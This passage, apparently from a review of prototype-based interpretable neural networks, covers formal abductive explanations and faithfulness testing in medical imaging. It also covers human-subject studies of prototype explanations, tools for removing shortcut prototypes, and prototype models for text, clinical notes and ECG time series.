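A display that shows three or ten prototypes leaves out the other terms in the sum that produces the prediction. To find out how many prototypes are enough, researchers use abductive explanations, a concept from formal logic. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's answer, so every other case with the same facts gets the same answer. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) applies this concept to latent space, where the facts are statements about encodings, such as the similarity between a patch and a prototype.

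An explanation is subset-minimal if no smaller selection of its facts would still guarantee the answer. It isn't necessarily the shortest possible explanation, since a different set of facts might be shorter.

PIP-Net makes the reasoning easy to follow because its presence scores can't exceed 1. The beagle in the earlier example had a class score of 8.5 from two prototypes. Suppose a rival breed has two other prototypes, with weights of 6 and 3. If the explanation leaves them out, both could be fully present and the rival could score 9, so the beagle prediction isn't guaranteed. If the explanation also gives the presence score of the prototype with weight 6, and it is only 0.1, the rival can score at most 0.6 + 3 = 3.6, so three prototypes are enough to guarantee the beagle prediction.

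Soria and colleagues calculated such explanations for several models and three sets of photographs. The table shows the average number of prototypes in the simple list, which starts with the highest scores. (The figure for TesNet on pets follows from the reported percentage. ProtoPool could be trained only on the birds.)

| Model | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
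| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |

Ten prototypes are therefore far too few to guarantee a typical ProtoPNet prediction. PIP-Net does best on birds, with an average of 18 prototypes, but the standard deviation was 38, so some photographs need many more. Starting with the prototypes that have a weight for the predicted class, as in the beagle example, reduced PIP-Net's average to 103 on flowers and 30 on pets. Soria and colleagues conclude that models with few, non-negative weights are the easiest to explain with a guarantee.

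The version that also uses the distances between prototypes builds its explanations from comparisons between one patch and one prototype. On the bird photographs, explanations for ProtoPNet averaged 1,349 comparisons with the more efficient of two methods. Finding them took about 41 minutes per photograph, compared with one second for the simple list. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, the calculation did not finish in the time allowed.

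The figures for the simple list cover a worst case that may never occur in a real photograph, so a shorter list could be right almost all the time. Soria and colleagues also did not prune the networks, and removing redundant prototypes would shorten the lists.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations* argues that such guarantees make misleading explanations impossible, but this is true only in the narrow sense that all cases with the same facts must get the same answer. The guarantee applies only after the encoder has processed the image, so the bird with a "head" on its stomach could still have a valid abductive explanation, as could a bird that the model recognized by its JPEG marks.

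### Few medical studies test their explanations

Le and colleagues examined how researchers check these explanations in medical imaging. Of the 101 papers they analyzed in detail, 26 give explicit explanations, 20 with parts of images and six with whole cases. Only four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. Most of the others show a few hand-picked images, report scores for the prototypes themselves, or check whether the heat maps overlap with lesions marked by experts.

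A heat map's overlap with a lesion is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. The score could still depend on the whole image, as with the large receptive fields that Carmichael and colleagues described, or the model could be responding to a meaningless feature of the lesion area.

The four studies used different tests. Gautam and colleagues replaced the pixels in chest X-rays that a heat map marked as unimportant, and checked whether the prototype's similarity score stayed the same. The other three measured changes in the prediction. Wei and colleagues removed points from brain scans, starting with the most important. Djoumessi and colleagues kept only the patches of retinal scans that were most similar to the prototypes. In a study of skin photographs and bone X-rays, Nauta and colleagues added artifacts to images and switched off individual prototypes.

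Le and colleagues recommend testing separately whether covering the highlighted region lowers the prototype's similarity score and whether removing the prototype changes the prediction. None of the four studies ran both tests. Both are needed because a prototype might respond to the highlighted region but barely affect the diagnosis, or it might determine the diagnosis while responding to something outside that region.

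Some medical models combine a prototype network with an ordinary classifier, so the exact arithmetic covers only part of the prediction. These models need an additional test, which is to switch off the prototypes. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the prototypes didn't drive it, even if the matching images look convincing.

Le and colleagues selected the 101 papers from 486 studies, mainly for new methods, so they are not a random sample. The figures show that the people who design these models rarely run such tests, but not how often routine applications include them. The effort involved is an unlikely reason, since covering a region or setting a prototype's weight to zero requires only the trained model and its test images, with no new work from doctors.

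## Do people understand these explanations and decide better with them?

Experiments with people take more planning than covering part of an image, but they can be cheap. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people online for 19 experiments, one of which had 50 participants and cost $70. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps: Grad-CAM, which explains an ordinary network's predictions after it makes them, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

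In the experiments with bird photographs, participants never saw the names of the species, so they had to rely on the explanations. In the first task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four species and had to pick the correct species. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
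|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet did best on this measure, but if half of the predictions had been right, its users would have judged only about 60% of all predictions correctly, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

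Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant saw an explanation. People might believe a computer's mistakes just as often without one. (With the species names hidden, a group without explanations would have had nothing to go on, so the researchers compared the results with chance instead.)

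The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly, so participants could succeed by finding the species the model ranked first. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26% with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet. The researchers did not test the two prototype models on misclassified photographs. That test matters more for a doctor, who needs to notice when the model's second choice is the right diagnosis.

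The displays were also simpler than the models' full explanations, which had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matching patches but not the weights, and they made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree. They mostly had to judge how similar the patches looked.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. But in the recipe experiment, prototypes helped people who expressed no preference for them, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it helps.

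### Do people see the same likeness as the model?

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each matched pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, so there was practically no relationship. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. The reported p-values imply only about ten data points for each, so both are weak evidence.

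Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) report a larger comparison in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They object that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover much more than the region that matched. Their participants instead saw outlines of the matching region and chose between two items, with the option to answer "both" or "none".

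In one experiment, participants judged whether a prototype showed a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In another, they judged whether the prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. The table gives the percentage of prototypes and matches that participants accepted. SPARROW is a variant of ProtoPNet designed to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope.

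| Model | Prototype is clear | Match looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Participants rejected more than half of the matches for every model, even though the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction. The percentages may be slightly too low, since someone who found both pairs similar might have picked only the better one. But the gap between the columns is large, especially for ProtoTree. Although its prototypes look clear, ProtoTree did badly on the body-part test, so a clear picture of a beak is poor evidence that the model detects beaks.

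In a third experiment, participants saw the ten prototypes with the highest similarity scores, along with the relative strength of each match and a number for its class. They then guessed which class the model had predicted. They guessed correctly 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 93% for TesNet, but only 49% for ProtoPool.

This looks much better than the HIVE results, but a participant could do well by counting which class number came up most often, without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also included only photographs for which the ten prototypes led to the same prediction as the full model. For ProtoPool, this was true of 12% of test photographs. So people can follow the final sum when it is short, but they often don't see the similarities it adds up.

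### What does a prototype stand for?

If people can't see why two patches match, one remedy is to tell them. Nauta and colleagues change the hue, texture or shape of a photograph and measure how much the similarity drops. To make the drops comparable, they adjusted the strength of each change so that all of them shifted the model's encodings by the same average amount. Their method can correct some natural misreadings of why patches match.

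One prototype that appeared to show webbed feet depended mostly on hue, and its best matches among other species were birds with red feet. Another appeared to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its matches suggested that it represented dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much alike, but for one photograph, one depended on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture.

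Nauta and colleagues did not test these descriptions on people, arguing that users can't know what the model finds important. This is true, but an experiment could ask people to predict which new photographs will match a prototype, with and without the description. If people predict better with the description, it has helped them understand the model.

Showing several patches per prototype, as PIP-Net does, is simpler. It can rule out some interpretations, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that viewers still have to work out what the patches have in common. One way to test whether they have done so is to ask them to find the same thing in a new image. *DisParQ* (2026) describes such a test with 120 participants, who saw a visualization of a prototype and chose among four regions of a new image or "none of the above". The model had identified all four regions, so telling the bird from the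 background was not enough to answer correctly.

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) instead handles color separately. One network processes the photograph in grayscale, and the other processes only the color of each small area. The model multiplies their scores at each position. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for color, the result is 0.18, and the user can see that the color didn't fit. The prototypes for every species also follow the same order of body parts, so a user can compare head with head and belly with belly.

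In the user study, 30 online workers saw LucidPPN's explanations and 30 saw PIP-Net's. Each worker answered ten questions about birds that both models had classified correctly. Each question showed the evidence for the model's two most probable species, without scores, and the worker picked the one they thought the model had chosen. Workers were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% for random guessing.

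This difference has a p-value of 0.044 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Separating color may not be what helped, because LucidPPN's display also lined up the body parts and marked them on a drawing of a bird. Both models classified every bird in the study correctly, so the study didn't test whether the explanations help people spot a model's mistakes.

Separating color from other visual features makes LucidPPN less sensitive to color changes. When Pach and colleagues randomly shifted the hues in the photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, while LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. Seeing gray and colored patches side by side gives users a way to anticipate the effect of such changes. On unaltered bird photographs, LucidPPN averaged 81.5%, 2.8 points below PIP-Net's published result.

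### Does the prediction help, or the explanation?

Bird experiments test whether people can follow a model, but doctors also need to make better decisions with it. The most direct evidence on whether they do concerns EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In intensive care, EEG can reveal seizures and other harmful patterns, but few people can read it well. Even the experts and trained annotators who labeled the data for *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) agreed with each other only 52% of the time.

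The team's model compares a new EEG sample with samples from past patients and assigns it to one of six classes. Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. The order was random for each person, which reduces the risk that practice explains the result.

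Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight participants improved. Agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62%. Participants took 32 seconds per sample instead of 25.

The 24-point gain is large, but the study was small. The researchers also chose samples on which experts largely agreed, so the study doesn't show how much the model helps with ambiguous ones. Whenever participants had help, they saw both a similar past sample and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities, so the gain is the combined effect of the two.

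A third condition with only the bar chart would have separated the chart's effect from the past sample's. If accuracy had been 70% with the chart alone, the sample would have added one point, compared with 16 points if it had been 55%. The chart alone could also explain the higher agreement and the extra time, since people who follow the same chart will agree more often and need time to read it.

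Studies should also report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, because average accuracy can rise even if users accept every one of the model's mistakes, as long as the model is more accurate than they are. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that clinicians' trust should be calibrated, which in practice means relying on the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

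*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Two groups of 25 people judged an AI driver in a simulated car race, and only one group saw prototypes of the situations behind the driver's decisions. The prototypes helped people anticipate the driver's failures without making them more confident overall. This is a good result, but randomly chosen situations might have helped too, and anticipating an AI's mistakes is different from making a better medical decision.

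IAIA-BL, developed by some of the same researchers as the EEG model, is the best-known prototype model for mammography. It matches regions of a breast lesion with learned patterns, and Le and colleagues use it to illustrate prototype-based reasoning in medicine. Its display shows what information a radiologist would have, but only a reader study that also tests radiologists with the prediction alone could show that this information improves diagnoses.

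### Letting users correct the model

Prototypes may help people more when they inspect a model before it goes into use. In skin photographs, some of PIP-Net's prototypes showed colored patches next to the lesion. Anyone can see that these patches are unrelated to cancer, so the prototypes revealed that the model had learned a shortcut.

Setting an unwanted prototype's weight to zero is an imperfect fix because the model learned its other weights with that prototype contributing. ProtoPDebug (Bontempelli et al., 2023) lets users forbid a prototype, then retrains the network with a penalty for using it. Retraining is slow, and the penalty discourages the network from learning the same thing again but may not prevent it.

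Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining the network. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the encoder and the prototypes and changes only the weights in the final sum. Many different sets of weights are nearly as good as the best one, $w^*$. The method approximates all of them at once as the weights $w$ that satisfy

$$\ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{T}H(w-w^*) \le \theta,$$

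where $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest possible loss and θ is the highest loss the user will accept, usually 10% more. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss grows as the weights move away from their best values, including how a change in one weight can make up for a change in another. To remove a prototype, the method looks for a solution in which its weight is exactly zero.

Suppose two prototypes both have a best weight of 1, the lowest loss is 1.0, and the limit is 1.1. If the prototypes are near duplicates, with

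$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

then simply deleting the first one raises the loss to 1.5. But if the second weight rises to 1.9 at the same time, the loss is only 1.095, so the removal is allowed. If the 0.9s were zeros, the second prototype couldn't compensate, and the method would report that removing the first is impossible within the limit.

To test this with users, Donnelly and colleagues added colored squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different color for each species. The resulting model had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers judged that 27 of them clearly focused on the squares. Online workers then looked through the prototypes and selected the ones that focused on a square for removal. The table shows the results after each method removed the prototypes the workers had selected.

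| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Set to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

ProtoPDebug's results had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so some of its models were much worse than the original. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet, but in other tests the "removed" prototypes regained some weight. Proto-RSet's main advantages are that removed prototypes stay removed and users see the result within seconds.

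The shortcut may remain because the encoder doesn't change. A prototype that seems to show a wing could still respond partly to a colored square elsewhere in the photograph.

The workers' feedback was less reliable than the table suggests. Of the 51 people who finished the task, the researchers rejected 20 because they had found at most two of the 27 clear cases or had removed more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. The other 31 removed 81 prototypes on average, three times as many as the researchers had listed. The extra removals did little harm to accuracy, but a hospital could not screen its reviewers this way because it has no list of right answers.

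Deleting a prototype is also a crude correction when it mixes useful and irrelevant content. *Personalized Interpretability* lets users sort the patches of such a prototype into two groups, which the model then turns into two prototypes. Other methods learn from people's preferences. Elhadri and colleagues note that this kind of human feedback works only if people can tell what a prototype means, which the experiments on similarity call into question.

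Bad feedback can make a model much less accurate. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion and found that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet could not remove the tenth without exceeding the loss limit. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

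They say the warning protected the model from an unreasonable request. That may be right, since the prototype could stand for something medically useful that its picture doesn't show. But the model might also depend heavily on a shortcut that appears in the test photographs too. Proto-RSet measures loss on the training data, so the better a shortcut predicts the labels there, the harder it is to remove. In the bird study, the researchers raised the limit from 10% to 20% above the lowest loss because they knew the training photographs contained a shortcut. A hospital that doesn't know whether its own data contains one would need photographs from elsewhere, without the suspected shortcut, to find out whether the warning is protecting useful knowledge or a flaw.

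## What is a prototype in text, time series or a table?

Most of the evidence on prototype learning so far comes from photographs, where neighboring pixels usually belong to the same thing. A square cut from a photograph of a sparrow can show its head, which people recognize without seeing the rest of the bird. Five neighboring words from a doctor's note may be only half a phrase, and two neighboring columns in a table of blood results may be unrelated. A prototype model for such data must either define parts differently or compare whole cases.

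### Whole reviews and single sentences

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, which compares whole texts. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each word. The final list represents the entire text. The similarity score is $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the prototype, so it runs from 0 to 1. After projection, each prototype is a training text that the user can read.

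One example is the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". It has a similarity of 0.69 to the prototype "good food but worst service", which has a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, and 0.30 to the prototype "service is really slow", which has a weight of 1.1. Together, the two prototypes add 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1, or about 1.8 points, to the negative class.

ProSeNet classified 106,000 restaurant reviews as positive or negative with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary recurrent network. But every review had fewer than 25 words.

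Even short prototypes contain irrelevant words, so ProSeNet looks for a shorter version with nearly the same encoding. A 20-word review has more than a million possible shortened versions, so the search drops one word at a time and keeps only the three best candidates. This cut the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy. The display shows the full review with the remaining words in capitals.

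Ming and colleagues also showed online workers a review and three prototypes, the model's best match and two chosen at random, and asked which prototype was closest to the review in sentiment. When most workers chose the same prototype, it was the model's match 62% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. An individual worker agreed with the majority 67% of the time, so the model was almost as good as a person at this task.

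Longer texts are harder to explain by similar examples. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) describes a ten-sentence review that complains about the wait, praises the food, complains about the waiter and concludes that the meal wasn't worth the money. It's hard to see why such a review resembles another one that also covers several things. The paper's model, ProtoryNet, encodes each sentence separately and matches it with the single nearest prototype, which is also a sentence. A recurrent network then makes the prediction from the sequence of matches.

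A sentence is probably the closest thing in text to an image patch, because people can usually understand it by itself. The table shows accuracy on six collections of reviews. DistilBERT is a compact black-box language model, and the last column gives results for a simple method that ignores word order.

| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | ProSeNet | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
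| IMDB | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| Amazon | 94.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Yelp | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90.3% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 86.9% | 78.5% |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Steam | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |

ProtoryNet scores an average of 1.9 points below DistilBERT when its encoder is fully trained, and it scores below the bag-of-words model on two datasets when the encoder is frozen. Hong and colleagues say that ProtoryNet's advantage over ProSeNet is on longer reviews. On reviews of more than 25 words, even the frozen version scored higher than ProSeNet in five of the six datasets. The exception was Rotten Tomatoes, where ProSeNet scored 85.9% and ProtoryNet 80.9%.

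ProtoryNet starts with 200 prototypes, and pruning left between 7 and 23 without reducing accuracy. A person can read that many in about a minute. But in the model for Amazon reviews, more than 40% of all sentences matched the same prototype, so readers learn little about any of those sentences from the match.

Because ProtoryNet matches by sentence, it also loses the simple sum at the end. ProSeNet multiplies similarities by weights and adds them up, while ProtoryNet passes them through a recurrent network and several more layers, which nobody could check by hand. The display gives each prototype a sentiment score, computed by running that sentence alone through the model. The same sentence could count for more or less when it follows three complaints.

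Some later models match short pieces of text and explain a prediction as a sum of contributions. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) describes ProtoLens, which marks the span of words in a new text that best fits each prototype sentence and gives each prototype a weight. The model in *Learning to Explain* (2025) clusters all training sentences, uses the cluster centers as prototypes and shows the nearest real sentence for each. It predicts a label for each sentence of a new text from that sentence's similarities to the prototypes, then adds up these predictions.

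This second model is a surrogate, a simpler model used to explain a large language model's classifications. Its explanations are post hoc, so they can misrepresent the original model.

### Prototypes inside a language model

Two designs from 2026 build prototypes into the language model itself. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), prototype $i$ adds

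$$a_{t,i}\,W p_i$$

to these scores at position $t$. Here $p_i$ is the prototype, $W$ is a matrix that converts it into one number per word, and $a_{t,i}$ is how active the prototype is at that position. Suppose $Wp_i$ is 2 for "fever", 1 for "cough" and −1 for "invoice". With an activation of 0.5, the prototype adds 1, 0.5 and −0.5. It always favors the same words, and only the strength changes.

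A user can find out what a prototype stands for by looking at the training passages where it is most active, checking which words it favors, or switching it off to see what changes. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, uses this evidence to write a short name and description for each prototype. The paper treats these as summaries of surface behavior, which help users interpret the prototypes but are not part of the calculation.

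*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention, the step that shares information between words, with a module based on prototypes. Each prototype is a list of learned parameters, and some come to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman". The model performs well at generating text and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

Prototypes of this kind stand for recurring concepts rather than typical patients or reviews. They may help researchers understand how a language model works, but they don't give a doctor a past case to compare with the current one.

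### Finding similar patients in hospital notes

ProtoPatient was designed for such comparisons. Van Aken and colleagues trained and tested it on 48,745 admission notes from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. It predicts which of 1,266 diagnosis codes a patient will have at discharge. Patients have 11 codes on average, so a single encoding of the whole note would lie between many prototypes.

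The model therefore encodes the note separately for each diagnosis. If $g_{pj}$ is the encoding of word $j$ in patient $p$'s note, the encoding for diagnosis $c$ is

$$v_{pc}=\sum_j s_{pcj}\,g_{pj}, \qquad s_{pcj}=\text{softmax}_j(g_{pj}\cdot w_c),$$

where $w_c$ is a learned list of numbers that picks out words relevant to the diagnosis. Suppose a note consists of the words "cough", "fever" and "bicycle". For pneumonia, their weights might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and for a head injury almost all the weight might be on "bicycle". A part is thus a weighted selection of words from anywhere in the note. The model then compares $v_{pc}$ with the one prototype for that diagnosis, $u_c$, and outputs $\sigma(-\|v_{pc}-u_c\|)$, where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because a distance can't be negative, this formula never gives more than 0.5. The output is useful for ranking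 patients by risk but isn't a realistic probability.

Van Aken and colleagues mainly report AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient with a diagnosis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. ProtoPatient averaged 86.9%, compared with 83.5% for PubMedBERT, the medical language model its encoder is based on. The gain was largest for rare diagnoses. On 1,118 notes from a different dataset, ProtoPatient reached 87.4% without retraining, and PubMedBERT reached 82.1%.

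The prototypes account for only part of ProtoPatient's performance. With 768 numbers per encoding, it scored 83.6%, slightly below the 84.1% of an ordinary classifier with the same word selection. With 256 numbers, ProtoPatient scored 86.9% and the classifier 84.7%.

The doctor sees the selected words next to those from the note of the past patient nearest to the learned prototype. For a man hit by a bicycle, for example, the display matches his loss of consciousness with the same symptom in the earlier patient. The model does not project the prototype onto this patient, so the patient only illustrates the prototype that the model used for comparison.

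Two doctors examined the output for 20 patients. Of the 23 prototypical patients for the main diagnoses, they found 21 typical and 17 helpful. They also judged whether the highlighted words described relevant risk factors for each diagnosis.

| Model's prediction | Diagnoses | Highlights mostly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 88 | 78 (89%) |
| Wrongly predicted | 71 | 50 (70%) |
| Missed | 44 | 22 (50%) |

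The highlights looked sensible for 70% of the diagnoses the model wrongly predicted. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since obesity is a risk factor for diabetes even in someone who doesn't have it. But it means a doctor can't rely on sensible highlights to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Van Aken and colleagues also tested faithfulness by hiding the highlighted words. For three serious diagnoses, performance fell faster than when they hid words chosen by four post hoc methods. However, the post hoc methods explained a different model, PubMedBERT, so the difference may partly reflect how sensitive each model is to missing words.

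The encoding of each word also contains information from the rest of the note, much like the encoding of each patch in a vision transformer. This is hard to avoid in text because a term like "SBP" can mean systolic blood pressure or spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an abdominal infection, and only the context shows which. Encoding each word separately, as IsoPartFormer does with the parts of a bird, would make the highlights more faithful but remove information that the model needs.

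### Heart traces as pictures, beats and windows

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as an ECG recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019) drew 15-second ECG clips from premature infants as images. They used the digit network of Li and colleagues, adding a loss term that keeps prototypes apart. Each of the ten prototypes stands for a whole clip, which the decoder draws as an image.

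The model classified clips as showing a normal heart rate, mild slowing, or moderate or severe slowing. Its accuracy was 93.1% with the new term and 92.1% without it. For pauses in breathing, accuracy was 82.3% with the term and 81.4% without it, but the standard deviations were almost four points, so this difference is not evidence of an improvement.

One prototype for moderate or severe slowing showed the beats gradually getting further apart, and another showed a single sudden gap. A clinician can see and name this difference. But the labels were based on heart-rate thresholds, such as 80 and 100 beats per minute, so measuring the gaps between beats would be enough to assign them. The task is therefore a good way to check whether prototypes show the right feature, but a poor test of whether the network is needed. Using more prototypes raised accuracy but made the pictures noisier.

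Ming and colleagues instead cut ECGs into single heartbeats. ProSeNet sorted them into five types with 23 prototypes, and two cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. Its accuracy was 97.7%, against 98.0% for an ordinary recurrent network. Precision, the share of beats assigned to a type that belong to it, averaged 85% against 90%, so ProSeNet produced more false positives.

A heartbeat is a natural part of a heart recording to use as a prototype because it has a clear beginning and end, and cardiologists already have names for its abnormal forms. But cutting the recording into single beats removes most of the information about rhythm, and some conditions are mainly disorders of rhythm.

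A more general choice is a window of time from anywhere in the recording. This lets a model match the same event at different moments, although *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) argues that existing prototype methods still lack the precise alignment in time that complex heart rhythms need. A window is also harder to read than a photograph of a beak, because it takes training to judge whether two ECG segments show the same abnormality.

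### Several measurements at once

Suppose the breathless patient's monitor records heart rate and oxygen. A window covering both could match a prototype because of the heart rate alone, even though the display shows both curves. Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) point out in *ProtoTSNet* that this problem hardly arises with the color channels of a photograph, which usually all matter. The variables in a time series can be much less closely related, and some may be noise.

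ProtoTSNet's prototypes cover all variables, but its encoder consists of many small encoders, typically 32, which each receive a random selection of variables. With ten variables and a selection rate of one half, each small encoder receives five. A final layer mixes their outputs, and its weights show how much each variable matters. On 30 public datasets, ProtoTSNet did best among the methods interpretable by design.

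*Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification* (Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl, 2021) instead learns separate prototypes for each variable. For example, heart rate might have the prototypes "steady" and "racing", and oxygen might have "stable" and "falling". The similarity score is 1 divided by the distance.

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
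| Heart rate steady | 4 | 0.25 |
| Heart rate racing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Oxygen stable | 5 | 0.2 |
| Oxygen falling | 0.25 | 4 |

The model joins the scores into one list, (0.25, 2, 0.2, 4), and compares it with a second set of prototypes, which are also lists of scores. A joint prototype at (0, 2, 0, 4) would stand for a racing heart with falling oxygen. It is only 0.32 away from the patient's list, so its score would be about 3.1. The user can read the typical curves for each variable and then the typical combinations of those curves.

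But the scores can become very large. A distance of 0.01 gives a score of 100, so one nearly perfect match could outweigh everything else in the list.

Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl first tested the model on artificial data with 64 classes. Each class was a different combination of patterns in three variables, with four possible patterns per variable. A fourth variable was irrelevant. The model classified every test case correctly and found exactly the patterns they had put in. This shows that the method can work, but they had built the data with the same two-level structure as the model.

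The real data came from people walking, running, sawing or imitating a seizure. Accuracy was 94%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The joint prototypes showed that imitated seizures had two typical patterns along one axis of movement, and that sawing shared one of them. Each single-variable prototype covers the full 30 seconds, so the user still has to find the relevant moment.

The three variables that the title calls "multi-modal" are the three axes of one movement sensor on the wrist, with the same units and timing. Combining them is a different problem from combining an X-ray with a note and a blood test.

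### ECG prototypes that doctors prefer

Hospitals usually record an ECG as 12 simultaneous traces, called leads. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare such recordings with segments of real ECGs from the training data. They say their model's several branches reflect how clinicians interpret an ECG.

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can learn good prototypes before anyone has decided what it should diagnose. Their model learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabeled ECGs. It is trained to give similar prototype scores to two ECGs from the same patient and different scores to ECGs from different patients.

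Once a labeled dataset is available, the model calculates how well each prototype separates patients with and without each diagnosis. If a prototype's average score is 0.8 with the diagnosis and 0.5 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups, the separation is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 3. An algorithm then assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis to maximize the total separation, without assigning any prototype more than once. Projection links each prototype to a real ECG with that diagnosis. The table shows AUROC on six datasets.

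| Dataset | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Pretrained, frozen | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 81.9% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 81.3% | 80.6% | 80.5% |
| ZZU pECG | 81.5% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| PTB-XL | 91.1% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| CinC Georgia | 88.3% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| CODE-15% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

Fine-tuning gave the best prototype model every time. The frozen version adapts to a new dataset in seconds and was more useful when labels were scarce. On the three datasets whose labels differ most from ordinary ECG interpretation (the first three in the table), the frozen version consistently beat training from scratch on small samples, down to 256 ECGs.

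Seven final-year medical students compared the frozen model with the one trained from scratch on 20 ECGs from PTB-XL. They accepted 91% of the frozen model's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66% for the other model. They also found 83% of the frozen model's matches convincing, compared with 68%. Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven people, so all seven must have favored the frozen model on both questions.

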